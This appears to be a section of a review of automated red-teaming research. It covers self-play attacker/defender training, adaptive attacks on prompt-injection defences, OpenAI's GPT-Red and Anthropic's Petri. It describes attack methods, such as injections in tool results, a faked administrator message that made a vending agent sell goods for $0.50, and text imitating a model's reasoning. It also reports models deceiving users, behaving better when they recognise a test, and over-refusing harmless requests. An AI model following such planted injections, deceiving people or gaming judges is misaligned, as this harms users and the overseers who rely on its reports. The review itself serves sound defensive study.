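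This objection to the theorem is sound, but it applies less to Self-RedTeam's actual training. Under the rewards in the first table, an attacker facing a defender that always refuses would earn the most by sending harmless requests. The defender would then earn 2 for answering them safely and 0 for refusing, which would give it an incentive to stop refusing. This is why half of the seeds are harmless.

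The test results also show no large, general rise in refusals of harmless requests. La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam lowered the share of harmless XSTest requests that Qwen models answered by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Over-refusal is still a danger for some models. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama by self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of a set of WildJailbreak requests that look harmful but aren't. With private reasoning, it answered 85.2%, and adding the examples of ordinary answers raised this to 93.6%.

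### What happens when the roles share weights

The other objection is that a model with one set of weights can't learn to attack without also changing how it defends.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise an objective fastest. The defender's objective is the average reward E[r], and the attacker's is −E[r]. If the two share weights, their full gradients are equal and opposite, so adding them gives zero and the model would learn nothing.

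La Malfa and colleagues nevertheless present a sum that isn't zero. The reason is that the weights affect the reward in two ways, through the attack that the model writes and through its response. Let **d** be the change that would improve the defence through the response, and **a** the change that would improve the attack through the prompt. Then:

- The full gradient of the defender's objective is **d** − **a**, because the defender would also benefit if the model wrote weaker attacks.
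- The full gradient of the attacker's objective is **a** − **d**, because the attacker would benefit from worse responses.
- In training, each role gets credit only for the text that it wrote, so the weights move along **d** + **a**.

Their equation is this last sum. It describes the training correctly, but they mistakenly equate it with the sum of the two objectives' gradients.

The objection survives this correction. If the weights take a small step of size η along **d**, to improve the defence, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

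η × (**a** · **d** − |**d**|²).

The second term is the ordinary effect of facing a better defender, and it would exist even if the roles had separate weights. The first term arises only from sharing weights. It is positive if the two directions tend to agree, so that learning to defend also makes the model better at writing attacks, and negative if they conflict. The mathematics doesn't determine the sign, which could vary between models and during training.

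La Malfa and colleagues expect the two roles to conflict. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the model less likely to write that attack again, so they conclude that the model avoids prompts it can already handle and settles into agreement with itself instead of finding stronger attacks. But an attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop attacks that fail, and it should. Sharing weights causes difficulty only when training one role has side effects on the other.

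Liu and colleagues did find one apparent side effect. In the attacker role, Llama refused about 25% of its rewriting tasks, which they attribute to its safety training carrying over into that role. The rate fell to 7% when they started training from a version of Llama with its tendency to refuse removed. The Qwen models refused at most 0.11% of the tasks.

### Separate adapters on one model

To separate the roles with few extra weights, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train two adapters, one for each role, in a method they call Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For example, instead of changing all one million numbers in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, training could adjust the 32,000 numbers in two thin matrices, 1,000 × 16 and 16 × 1,000, whose product is added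 to the original. The software switches on only the adapter for the current role, so changing the defender's weights no longer alters the attacker's.

The adapter attackers were much stronger than the shared-weight ones. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests and sent the results to the original model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 3B model, the attack success rate was 18% with shared weights and 35% with adapters. For the 7B model, it was 9% and 24%. These gaps are probably not due to chance.

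Some of the gap at 3B has little to do with better adversarial reasoning. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the attacks, reprinted in the paper, the shared-weight attacker often wrote advice about improving the prompt instead of an actual prompt. The 7B attacker with shared weights usually completed the task but disguised its attacks poorly. The adapter attacks were also longer, at about 250 tokens compared with 90 for the 7B model.

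Stronger attackers didn't reliably produce stronger defenders. The next table shows the attack success rates against the defenders on four collections of jailbreaks, first for shared weights and then for adapters.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% / 72.1% | 72.6% / 75.6% | 66.1% / 70.6% |
| HarmBench | 15.6% / 8.8% | 15.6% / 15.6% | 5.6% / 9.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.4% / 12.2% | 17.8% / 16.9% | 11.6% / 13.1% |
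| DAN | 60.3% / 32.0% | 42.3% / 38.3% | 46.7% / 44.6% |

The adapter defender was clearly better at 3B, and the 7B results were mixed. At 14B, the defender with shared weights was ahead on three of the four comparisons. If sharing weights seriously weakened the defender's practice, the adapter defender should have won at every size.

One possible reason is that separation helps the defender while the adapter's small size holds it back. Self-RedTeam adjusts every weight in the model, whereas the largest adapter for the 14B model adds only about 2% to the number of weights. Comparing two adapters with a single shared adapter would isolate the effect of separation.

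La Malfa and colleagues also tested each method's attackers against the other method's defenders. The adapter attackers succeeded against the shared-weight defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while the shared-weight attackers succeeded against the adapter defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. They conclude that the shared-weight defender is more permissive, but the two defenders faced different attackers, and the adapter attackers were already known to be stronger.

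Adapter training was sometimes unstable. In some runs the model produced nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks, and larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this. But adapters reduced the smallest model's general ability less than Self-RedTeam did. Average accuracy on reasoning tests was 74.5% for the original 3B model, 73.8% with the adapter and 67.1% after Self-RedTeam.

### Two models with different goals

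Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, go further and use two complete models. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, also drops the zero-sum rewards.

In a zero-sum game, anything bad for the defender is good for the attacker. If the defender must either answer helpfully or steer away from harm, an attacker can win by confusing it into writing gibberish, which does neither. The defender then practises against confusing prompts instead of persuasive ones. Self-RedTeam's rewards limit this problem, because gibberish in reply to a harmful request would probably count as harmless but not as a refusal, which earns the attacker more than a refusal but less than a harmful answer.

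In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker wins on a harmful request if the defender complies and on a harmless one if the defender steers away from it, and it can't win in either case by writing gibberish.

The judge compares responses in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at rating one on an absolute scale. The attacker rewrites each request in two ways, and the defender writes two responses to each rewrite. The judge picks the better response to each rewrite, then compares the two winners to decide which attack was better. The judge sees the original request but not the rewrites, so the attacker has less opportunity to manipulate it. However, an attacker could change the subject of a harmless request and make a good answer look evasive, so a separate check rejects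 rewrites that don't keep the original meaning.

Paulus and colleagues compared results for Qwen2.5 7B, including those from a version of AdvGame that uses scores instead of pairs. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the target. PAIR refines readable prompts, and GCG adds strings of characters that look random.

| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, scores | AdvGame, pairs |
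|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 25.3% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 94.4% |

AdvGame was much safer against readable attacks but refused harmless requests slightly more often. The pairs version did far better than the scores version, so much of the gain seems to come from the form of the reward rather than from separate weights. On Llama, the pairs version also cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

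AdvGame also used a larger judge and far more computation. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type. Nobody has compared shared and separate weights using the same judge, rewards and amount of computation.

In theory, AdvGame avoids the problem of having both useful and useless equilibria. Training penalises each model for moving away from its original behaviour, and Paulus and colleagues show that this leaves exactly one equilibrium. They assume an idealised model that can set the probability of each response independently. Having only one equilibrium also doesn't guarantee safety, because the penalty leaves some probability on every response that the original model might have given.

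### Replaying old failures

A defender that practises only against the current attacker may forget how to resist tactics that the attacker has abandoned. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety Self-Play, in which one model again plays both attacker and defender. The system saves past rounds and makes the model practise the ones where it earned a low reward.

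The difficulty is choosing which rounds to replay. Always replaying the worst ones would neglect cases that the system has rarely tried, and its estimate of how hard those are may be wrong. Wang and colleagues use a rule called the upper confidence bound. In its standard form, each case gets the score

estimated value + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the total number of choices so far, n is the number of times the system has chosen this case, and c sets how much to favour neglected cases. Here a case has high value if the model did badly on it. The second term shrinks each time the system chooses a case, so attention gradually moves to others unless the case remains difficult.

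Wang and colleagues report that the method clearly beats training on fixed sets of attacks. That comparison doesn't show how much the replay adds to ordinary self-play. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* also claims to be the first to apply self-play to language model safety, overlooking Self-RedTeam, which appeared in 2025.

### Predicting one's own failures

An attacker in these games can win by trial and error, without understanding why the defender fails. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe many failures of language models as inconsistencies between a model's responses. They suggest training models to be consistent with their own descriptions of themselves, a task that comes closer to self-knowledge.

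For red teaming, the model would receive a rule and write an input that it expects will cause it to break the rule. The software would then give this input to the same model in a new session. The attempt scores 0 if the model breaks the rule and −1 if it doesn't. Successful inputs could later be used to train the model to follow the rule when it receives them.

This is a proposal without an experiment, and the score has a weakness. A model trained to raise it can do so by predicting its failures better or by breaking rules more easily. One solution would be to update the model only on the input it writes and not on its response, as Self-RedTeam does for its attacker. Pres and colleagues recognise that consistency training can go wrong, for example by making a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining it with ordinary rewards for helpfulness, or limiting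 how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

### Breaking and repairing code

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) also uses self-play, but on program code. Its method, Self-play SWE-RL, gives one model a prompt to insert a bug into a real software project and another prompt to repair it. Both roles can run commands and edit files, and both update the same weights. The method uses the project's tests to judge the results.

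The experiment compared full self-play with a repair-only version, in which the model trained on bugs from earlier rounds of self-play but didn't create new ones. Full self-play gave better results. Since the model practised on model-made bugs in both versions, the advantage must come from continuing to create bugs. The new bugs may have matched the model's current weaknesses better, or practice at breaking code may have helped the model repair it.

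Sharing weights may cause less conflict when the two roles are breaking and repairing programs than it does in jailbreak training. A model needs to understand a program both to break it subtly and to repair it, so the two roles may benefit from many of the same weight changes. In jailbreak training, the attacker must write the kind of text that safety training teaches the defender to avoid.

Tests are a more objective judge than a language model, but they can have the same gaps as a checklist. If the tests for the file service use a single account, removing the ownership check wouldn't count as a bug, so the model would get no practice finding or repairing that kind of flaw.

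### When the judge is wrong

All the guarantees in this area concern what the judge rewards. If WildGuard labels a harmful response safe, that response satisfies Self-RedTeam's theorem. AdvGame's single equilibrium also reflects its judge's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

Random mistakes do fairly little damage. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful responses at random and rewards each one it misses with 0.5, as if it were a safe answer. A harmful response then earns

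0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.85

on average, so refusing is still much better. The judge would have to miss two thirds of harmful responses before they became as rewarding as a refusal.

Systematic mistakes are far more serious, because the defender can earn a reward every time it causes a kind of harm the judge overlooks. Training an attacker doesn't help. In a zero-sum game, the attacker loses whenever the judge calls a response safe, so it learns to avoid the prompts that would expose the judge's blind spot. But the attacker wins when the judge mistakes a safe response for a harmful one, so it learns to provoke these false alarms, and the defender may learn to refuse requests it should answer.

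Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam only taught models to score well with WildGuard, the judge used in training. They trained a 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. It did better than the model trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. Trained models also resisted adaptive attacks better when GPT-4o or a HarmBench classifier judged the results. Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, confirmed that Self-RedTeam made Qwen safer, although the improvement against PAIR was smaller than in the original study. The gains are therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of one judge, though these checks can't detect a kind of harm that all the judges miss.

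## How far has trained automated red teaming gone, and what does it miss?

The self-play experiments on Qwen and Llama used small models and short training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker that it trained by self-play at about the same scale as the reinforcement learning of its production models. GPT-Red found working prompt injections in far more test scenarios than human red teamers did. GPT-5.6, which was trained against GPT-Red's attacks, resists injections much better than earlier models. It is less clear how well GPT-5.6 resists kinds of attack that GPT-Red never trained on, and public benchmarks omit some kinds.

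### The first automated red team

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had DeepMind's model Gopher write questions for a chatbot, which was also Gopher, prompted to hold a conversation. A smaller model marked the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. The attacker wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt, with no handwritten tests, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The attacker and the target had the same weights at this stage, so in one sense a model was already attacking itself.

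Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker when the chatbot replied offensively, and the attacker's success rate rose above 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. They had tried to prevent this by penalising the attacker for moving away from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. The penalty limits how far the attacker can narrow its approach, but does not reward it for finding a second weakness.

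Perez and colleagues recommend automated red teaming to supplement human testing, partly because the model that marks the replies can miss whole classes of failure. The two methods also seem to produce different kinds of questions. The human adversaries' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is a poor test

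Many developers test a defence on stored attacks that worked on earlier models, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

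Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the best ones to write more. In one version, a model gets five tries per session and receives the target's response and a score after each. It runs 32 sessions for each attack task, and reinforcement learning updates its weights between sessions. The table gives results for five of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
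|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

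The standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those figures were accurate for the benchmark's attacks, but were almost no help in predicting how well the defenses would resist an attacker who adapts.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences with earlier research on image classifiers. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Training helped only when an algorithm kept searching for new attacks as the classifier learned, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. This is a good argument for self-play, which also generates new attacks during training, but it suggests that self-play may not protect a model against kinds of attack it doesn't explore.

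People were still the best attackers in this study. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and people 100%. The comparison favours people, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of contestants beat it.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. They trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injections, with some jailbreaks, and mixed in ordinary tasks so it would keep its other skills.

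In a typical round, the software picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as searching a company's documents for customer feedback. It also picks one place where an outsider could have planted text, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent upload private data. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original search result. It writes an attack in a file and tests it on the defender using a tool that returns a record of what the defender did. It can revise the attack and try again. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the software inserts it into the task and lets the defender continue.

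An enforced threat model limits what GPT-Red can change. It can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions for the agent. The software sometimes adds other limits, such as requiring the attack to match the format of the text it replaces or stay within a certain length. Ordinary programs and language models check each attack, and an invalid one gets no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing things that no real outsider controls.

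In outline, the rewards for a prompt injection are

attacker: valid × goal achieved,

defender: attack resisted × task completed,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. (The actual rewards vary by task, and a jailbreak earns more the closer the response comes to a maximally harmful answer.) A defender that refuses everything never completes its task, so it earns nothing. This removes the attraction of the useless but safe defender that La Malfa and colleagues described.

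The tool for querying the defender makes a large difference even without training. In one experiment, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it made its queries one after another, learning from each response, than when it sent the same number of independent attacks. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues provides evidence that the Self-RedTeam study lacked. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender on held-out tests. All three attackers wrote disguised attacks, so practice on disguised attacks alone can't explain the benefit.

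### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red's predecessors against a single defender. These attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies, much as Gopher had converged on one word.

A small example shows why more defenders help. Suppose there are two styles of attack, with these chances of success:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
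| Style A | 60% | 5% |
| Style B | 40% | 50% |

An attacker that faces only the first defender does best by always using style A, so training will push it to do that. If it faces each defender half the time, always using A succeeds on 32.5% of tries and always using B on 45%. Finding out which style works on the current defender and then using it succeeds on 55%, not counting the tries used to find out. Training against both defenders therefore gives the attacker an incentive to learn both styles and to probe before choosing one.

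A single defender that keeps learning should eventually block style A, and Liu and colleagues found that self-play made attacks more varied. But the attacker can then switch entirely to style B, so it may still use only one style at a time.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight to check whether training against varied defenders had made the attacker specialise. Many attacks didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to particular defenders.

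### How good an attacker is GPT-Red?

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports the best-known result. In a copy of a public contest in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The gap between GPT-Red and the human attackers reflects access to the target as well as skill. Each scenario apparently came with one stored human attack, which Wallace and colleagues removed so that the model could write its own. GPT-Red could try its attack on GPT-5.1 and revise it before submitting. Without that access, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. Access raised its success rate substantially, and GPT-Red's training raised the rate further.

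This also helps to explain why people did so much better in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which pooled the attempts of hundreds of people. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of succeeding, at least one of 20 attacks on the same scenario would succeed 94% of the time. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't try. Companies also still pay people to find attacks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading models.

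GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by faking data that marked its message as coming from a trusted administrator.

In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to steal data from a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Training seems to help most with attacks that take persistence.

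### How much safer is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The announcement and Wallace et al. report several tests of the result.

| Test | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Above 96% |
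| Stored human attacks from the contest | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Above 50%, up to 89% |

The first two rows both cover direct injections, but the failure rate is about 80 times higher in the second. The second set consists entirely of one especially strong class of attack, in which planted text looks like the model's private reasoning and the model treats it as its own conclusion. An average over a broad set of attacks can hide such a weakness.

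The last row is the hardest test of whether the training carries over. For some tests, Wallace and colleagues divided GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, they held out whole datasets, and they kept all coding-agent tasks out of the injection training. GPT-5.6 did much better than earlier models, but 11% to nearly half of the attacks still worked, depending on the test. Some of those failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise prevents any model from reaching 100% on some tests. They also say that real attackers would succeed less often than GPT-Red did in the contest's scenarios, because the test left out a deployed model's other safeguards.

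The tests may also have been too easy, because GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks during the tests, but its weights were never updated against GPT-5.6's defences. Some of the attackers that Nasr and colleagues used were trained against their targets in this way. A stricter test would train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure how far the success rate rises.

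The comparison with GPT-5.1 also can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways. Isolating GPT-Red's effect would require comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red very likely had some effect, given the size of the gain on attacks that imitate reasoning, and the smaller self-play experiment also supports this. OpenAI says the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

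Models are still more vulnerable to indirect injections, which reach an agent through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August update to OpenAI's safety report in which attacks succeeded more often in agentic tests than in chat. In OpenAI's tests, the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). At the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

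### Is GPT-Red reasoning about its own outputs?

GPT-Red is derived from GPT-5.5 and learned to break it, so at the start of training it was attacking a model very close to itself. But training changed its weights, and it runs in a separate session from its target. It is also separate from the models OpenAI releases. Its attacks are therefore more like one model critiquing a related model than a model critiquing its own output.

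Like the best attackers in the study by Kang and colleagues, GPT-Red can use information from the target's session. Its query tool sometimes returns the full record of that session, so GPT-Red doesn't need the target to explain its behavior.

In its recorded runs, GPT-Red seems to experiment more than introspect. In one run, it wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time. In another, it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities. Its reward depends on whether the attack works, so it could do well without understanding why the defender fails.

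Shared ancestry might still help. For example, a descendant of GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at imitating the reasoning of OpenAI's models. To test this, researchers could give another company's model the same training and compare the two attackers. They could also remove GPT-Red's query tool and see whether it predicts the failures of related models better than those of equally robust unrelated models. Wallace and colleagues report neither experiment. The second would resemble the self-prediction task that Pres and colleagues proposed.

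### Petri, a search for misbehaviour

Anthropic released a different kind of automated red-teaming tool, Petri, in October 2025. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current guide to the tool, a person first writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation or a suspicion, such as that the model might deceive its user to protect a goal. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario, talks to the target over many turns and simulates the results of any tools the target uses. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript against a fixed set of criteria.

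GPT-Red learns to achieve a given goal against a resisting defender, while Petri explores how a model behaves in situations that may contain no attacker. In its first run, on 14 leading models, Petri found cases of deception and of models reporting apparent wrongdoing on their own initiative, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

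Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops it with the UK AI Security Institute. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The May 2026 version separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. A developer could use the same model in both roles, as Perez and colleagues first did.

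Simulated scenarios may look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To address this, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make its scenarios more realistic, and it also added 70 new scenarios. Test recognition is less of a problem for GPT-Red, because most of its targets fail despite any advantage they get from recognising the test. But when GPT-Red finds nothing, the target may have recognised the test and resisted an attack that would fool it in ordinary use.

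### What public benchmarks leave out

Neither GPT-Red nor Petri can find failures that nobody asks it to look for. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, investigated how much of the known range of attacks public benchmarks cover. In this audit, published in May, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into a catalogue of 507 entries. Of these, 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for generating attacks. (The catalogue is partly a forecast, since 106 entries are placeholders for attacks that none of the papers mentions.)

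They then drew a grid with four targets and six techniques. The techniques are overriding instructions, persuasion, disguising the text, using images or sound, indirect injection, and interfering with the model's internal workings. Three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the 24 combinations.

| Attacker's aim | Closest STRIDE type | Techniques tested, out of six |
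|---|---|---|
| Get harmful text | Tampering | 4 |
| Hijack tools | Elevation of privilege | 1 |
| Extract information | Information disclosure | 1 |
| Disrupt the service | Denial of service | 0 |

Three more benchmarks added no new combinations. The gap in denial-of-service testing matters because such attacks already work. One published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, so a test that checked only the answers would miss it. Another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. No benchmark tests interference with a model's internals either, although this usually requires access to the weights.

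Coverage looks better by some other measures than the 25% figure suggests. The covered combinations contain about 80% of the catalogue's entries, because researchers have written most about the attacks that benchmarks test. Five of the 24 combinations have no entries, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test one of these, the use of indirect injection to extract information, so the catalogue is incomplete. Iyer and colleagues also looked only at public benchmarks, and companies may test more in private.

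The grid leaves out two STRIDE types, spoofing and repudiation, because it treats them as not applying to attacks on a model in use. That is hard to accept for spoofing, since GPT-Red fooled the vending machine by posing as an administrator, and some of its other attacks imitate the model's own reasoning. Nasr and colleagues also found that their attacks on one trained defence mostly imitated the system's own instructions. Repudiation could also apply to an agent, for example if an attacker made it delete a file and the log recorded only that the user's assistant deleted it.

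GPT-Red's training covers more of the grid than the public benchmarks do, including injections hidden in images. Its listed goals include stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files. Deleting files can deny someone a service, but the list doesn't include running up a victim's costs or severely slowing a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks than on other injections.

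### Adversarial reasoning with the threat model supplied

GPT-Red meets two of the criteria from threat modelling very well. Every attack has a specific opponent with limited powers, and every success demonstrates that the attack works. Most language models that list threats neither specify such an opponent nor demonstrate an attack. But people and software choose GPT-Red's opponent, goal and entry point, and those choices are much of the work of threat modelling. In Petri, people similarly decide what to look for when they write the seeds. Petri also gives the auditor powers that a real attacker may lack, such as rewinding a conversation, so a finding shows that the target can misbehave, but not that a particular outsider could make it do so.

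The rate of false alarms depends on how results are judged. A program can confirm that private data reached a forbidden address, but deciding whether a model deceived someone takes interpretation, so Petri's findings need more human checking than most of GPT-Red's. Even attacks that score well on automatic tests need some checking. Nasr and colleagues verified theirs by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

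Nobody can calculate recall for either tool, because there is no complete list of the failures in a frontier model. GPT-Red's 84% is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one attack. A scenario may allow many attacks, so a developer who blocks the one it found may leave others open.

Neither tool has to break a goal into alternatives and required steps, or rank the attacks it finds. But GPT-Red could supply some of the numbers for such a ranking. Wallace and colleagues recorded how many tokens it used to find each successive attack on the coding agent, and an analyst could enter such counts at the leaves of an attack tree. They would be upper limits, since a better attacker might find the same weakness with fewer tokens.

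## What can go wrong when models are trained to attack?

People choose GPT-Red's targets, so anyone else who obtained the model could choose different ones. Attack training could also make the model behave worse in general, or give it skills that it then uses on systems nobody told it to attack. Researchers have measured how well models attack far more carefully than how learning to attack affects them.

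### The same skill in other hands

Finding flaws is dual use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that a model that finds software vulnerabilities efficiently is useful to developers, but that malicious actors can use the same vulnerabilities to break into systems faster and on a larger scale. In the file service, a thief's model can find the missing ownership check as easily as the owner's model can.

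In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI writes that it keeps the attacker internal and separate from its deployed models so that adversaries can't get its malicious capabilities. The deployed models still become more robust by training on its attacks. GPT-Red would be valuable to criminals even now. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, more than 90% of its strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model and just under 23% worked on GPT-5.6, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

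Self-RedTeam trains one set of weights to play both attacker and defender, so the finished defender is also a trained attacker. It resists jailbreaks better than the original model did, but a successful jailbreak might bring out more attacking skill than the original model had.

Outside comment on GPT-Red has been limited. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects human expertise to remain very important, but this concerns the model's usefulness more than its danger. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, told reporters that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing". The computation involved makes this plausible, but OpenAI has also published a detailed description of the method.

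### How much does special training add?

Withholding GPT-Red would achieve little if ordinary models could do the same things. Special training clearly helped with prompt injection, since GPT-Red kept solving harder tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled with the same tools. But general models are already very strong at breaking into computer networks.

The UK AI Security Institute measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the results,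 and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. This is sophisticated adversarial reasoning, although the models applied it to somebody else's work rather than to their own outputs.

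Real attacks would usually be harder. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and all the runs attacked the same network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

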